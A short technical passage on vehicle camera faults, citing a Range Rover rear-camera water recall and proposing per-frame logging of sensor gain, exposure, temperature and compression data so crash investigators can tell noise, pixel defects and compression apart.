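Recalls for camera faults often concern the picture shown to the driver. *Jaguar recalls over 93K Range Rovers due to water pooling* (Miller, 2026) describes one such recall, involving water around the rear-view camera. This recall is evidence that cameras degrade in service, but not that an automated function failed as a result.

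These records do not separate sensor noise, pixel defects and compression, so they can't show how many crashes each has caused. The lack of recorded cases is not evidence that such crashes don't happen. An investigator who knows only that a car failed to detect a vehicle in the dark can't tell whether the sensor collected too little light, a stripe in the image crossed the vehicle, or video compression smoothed the vehicle out of the image.

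Carmakers could make such cases easier to investigate by recording the gain, exposure time, sensor temperature, checksum errors, number of defective pixels and QP for every frame. At 20 bytes per frame, this would take about 2 megabytes per camera per hour of driving. They could also save a few uncompressed frames from just before a crash, since the compressed video may no longer show what the sensor recorded.
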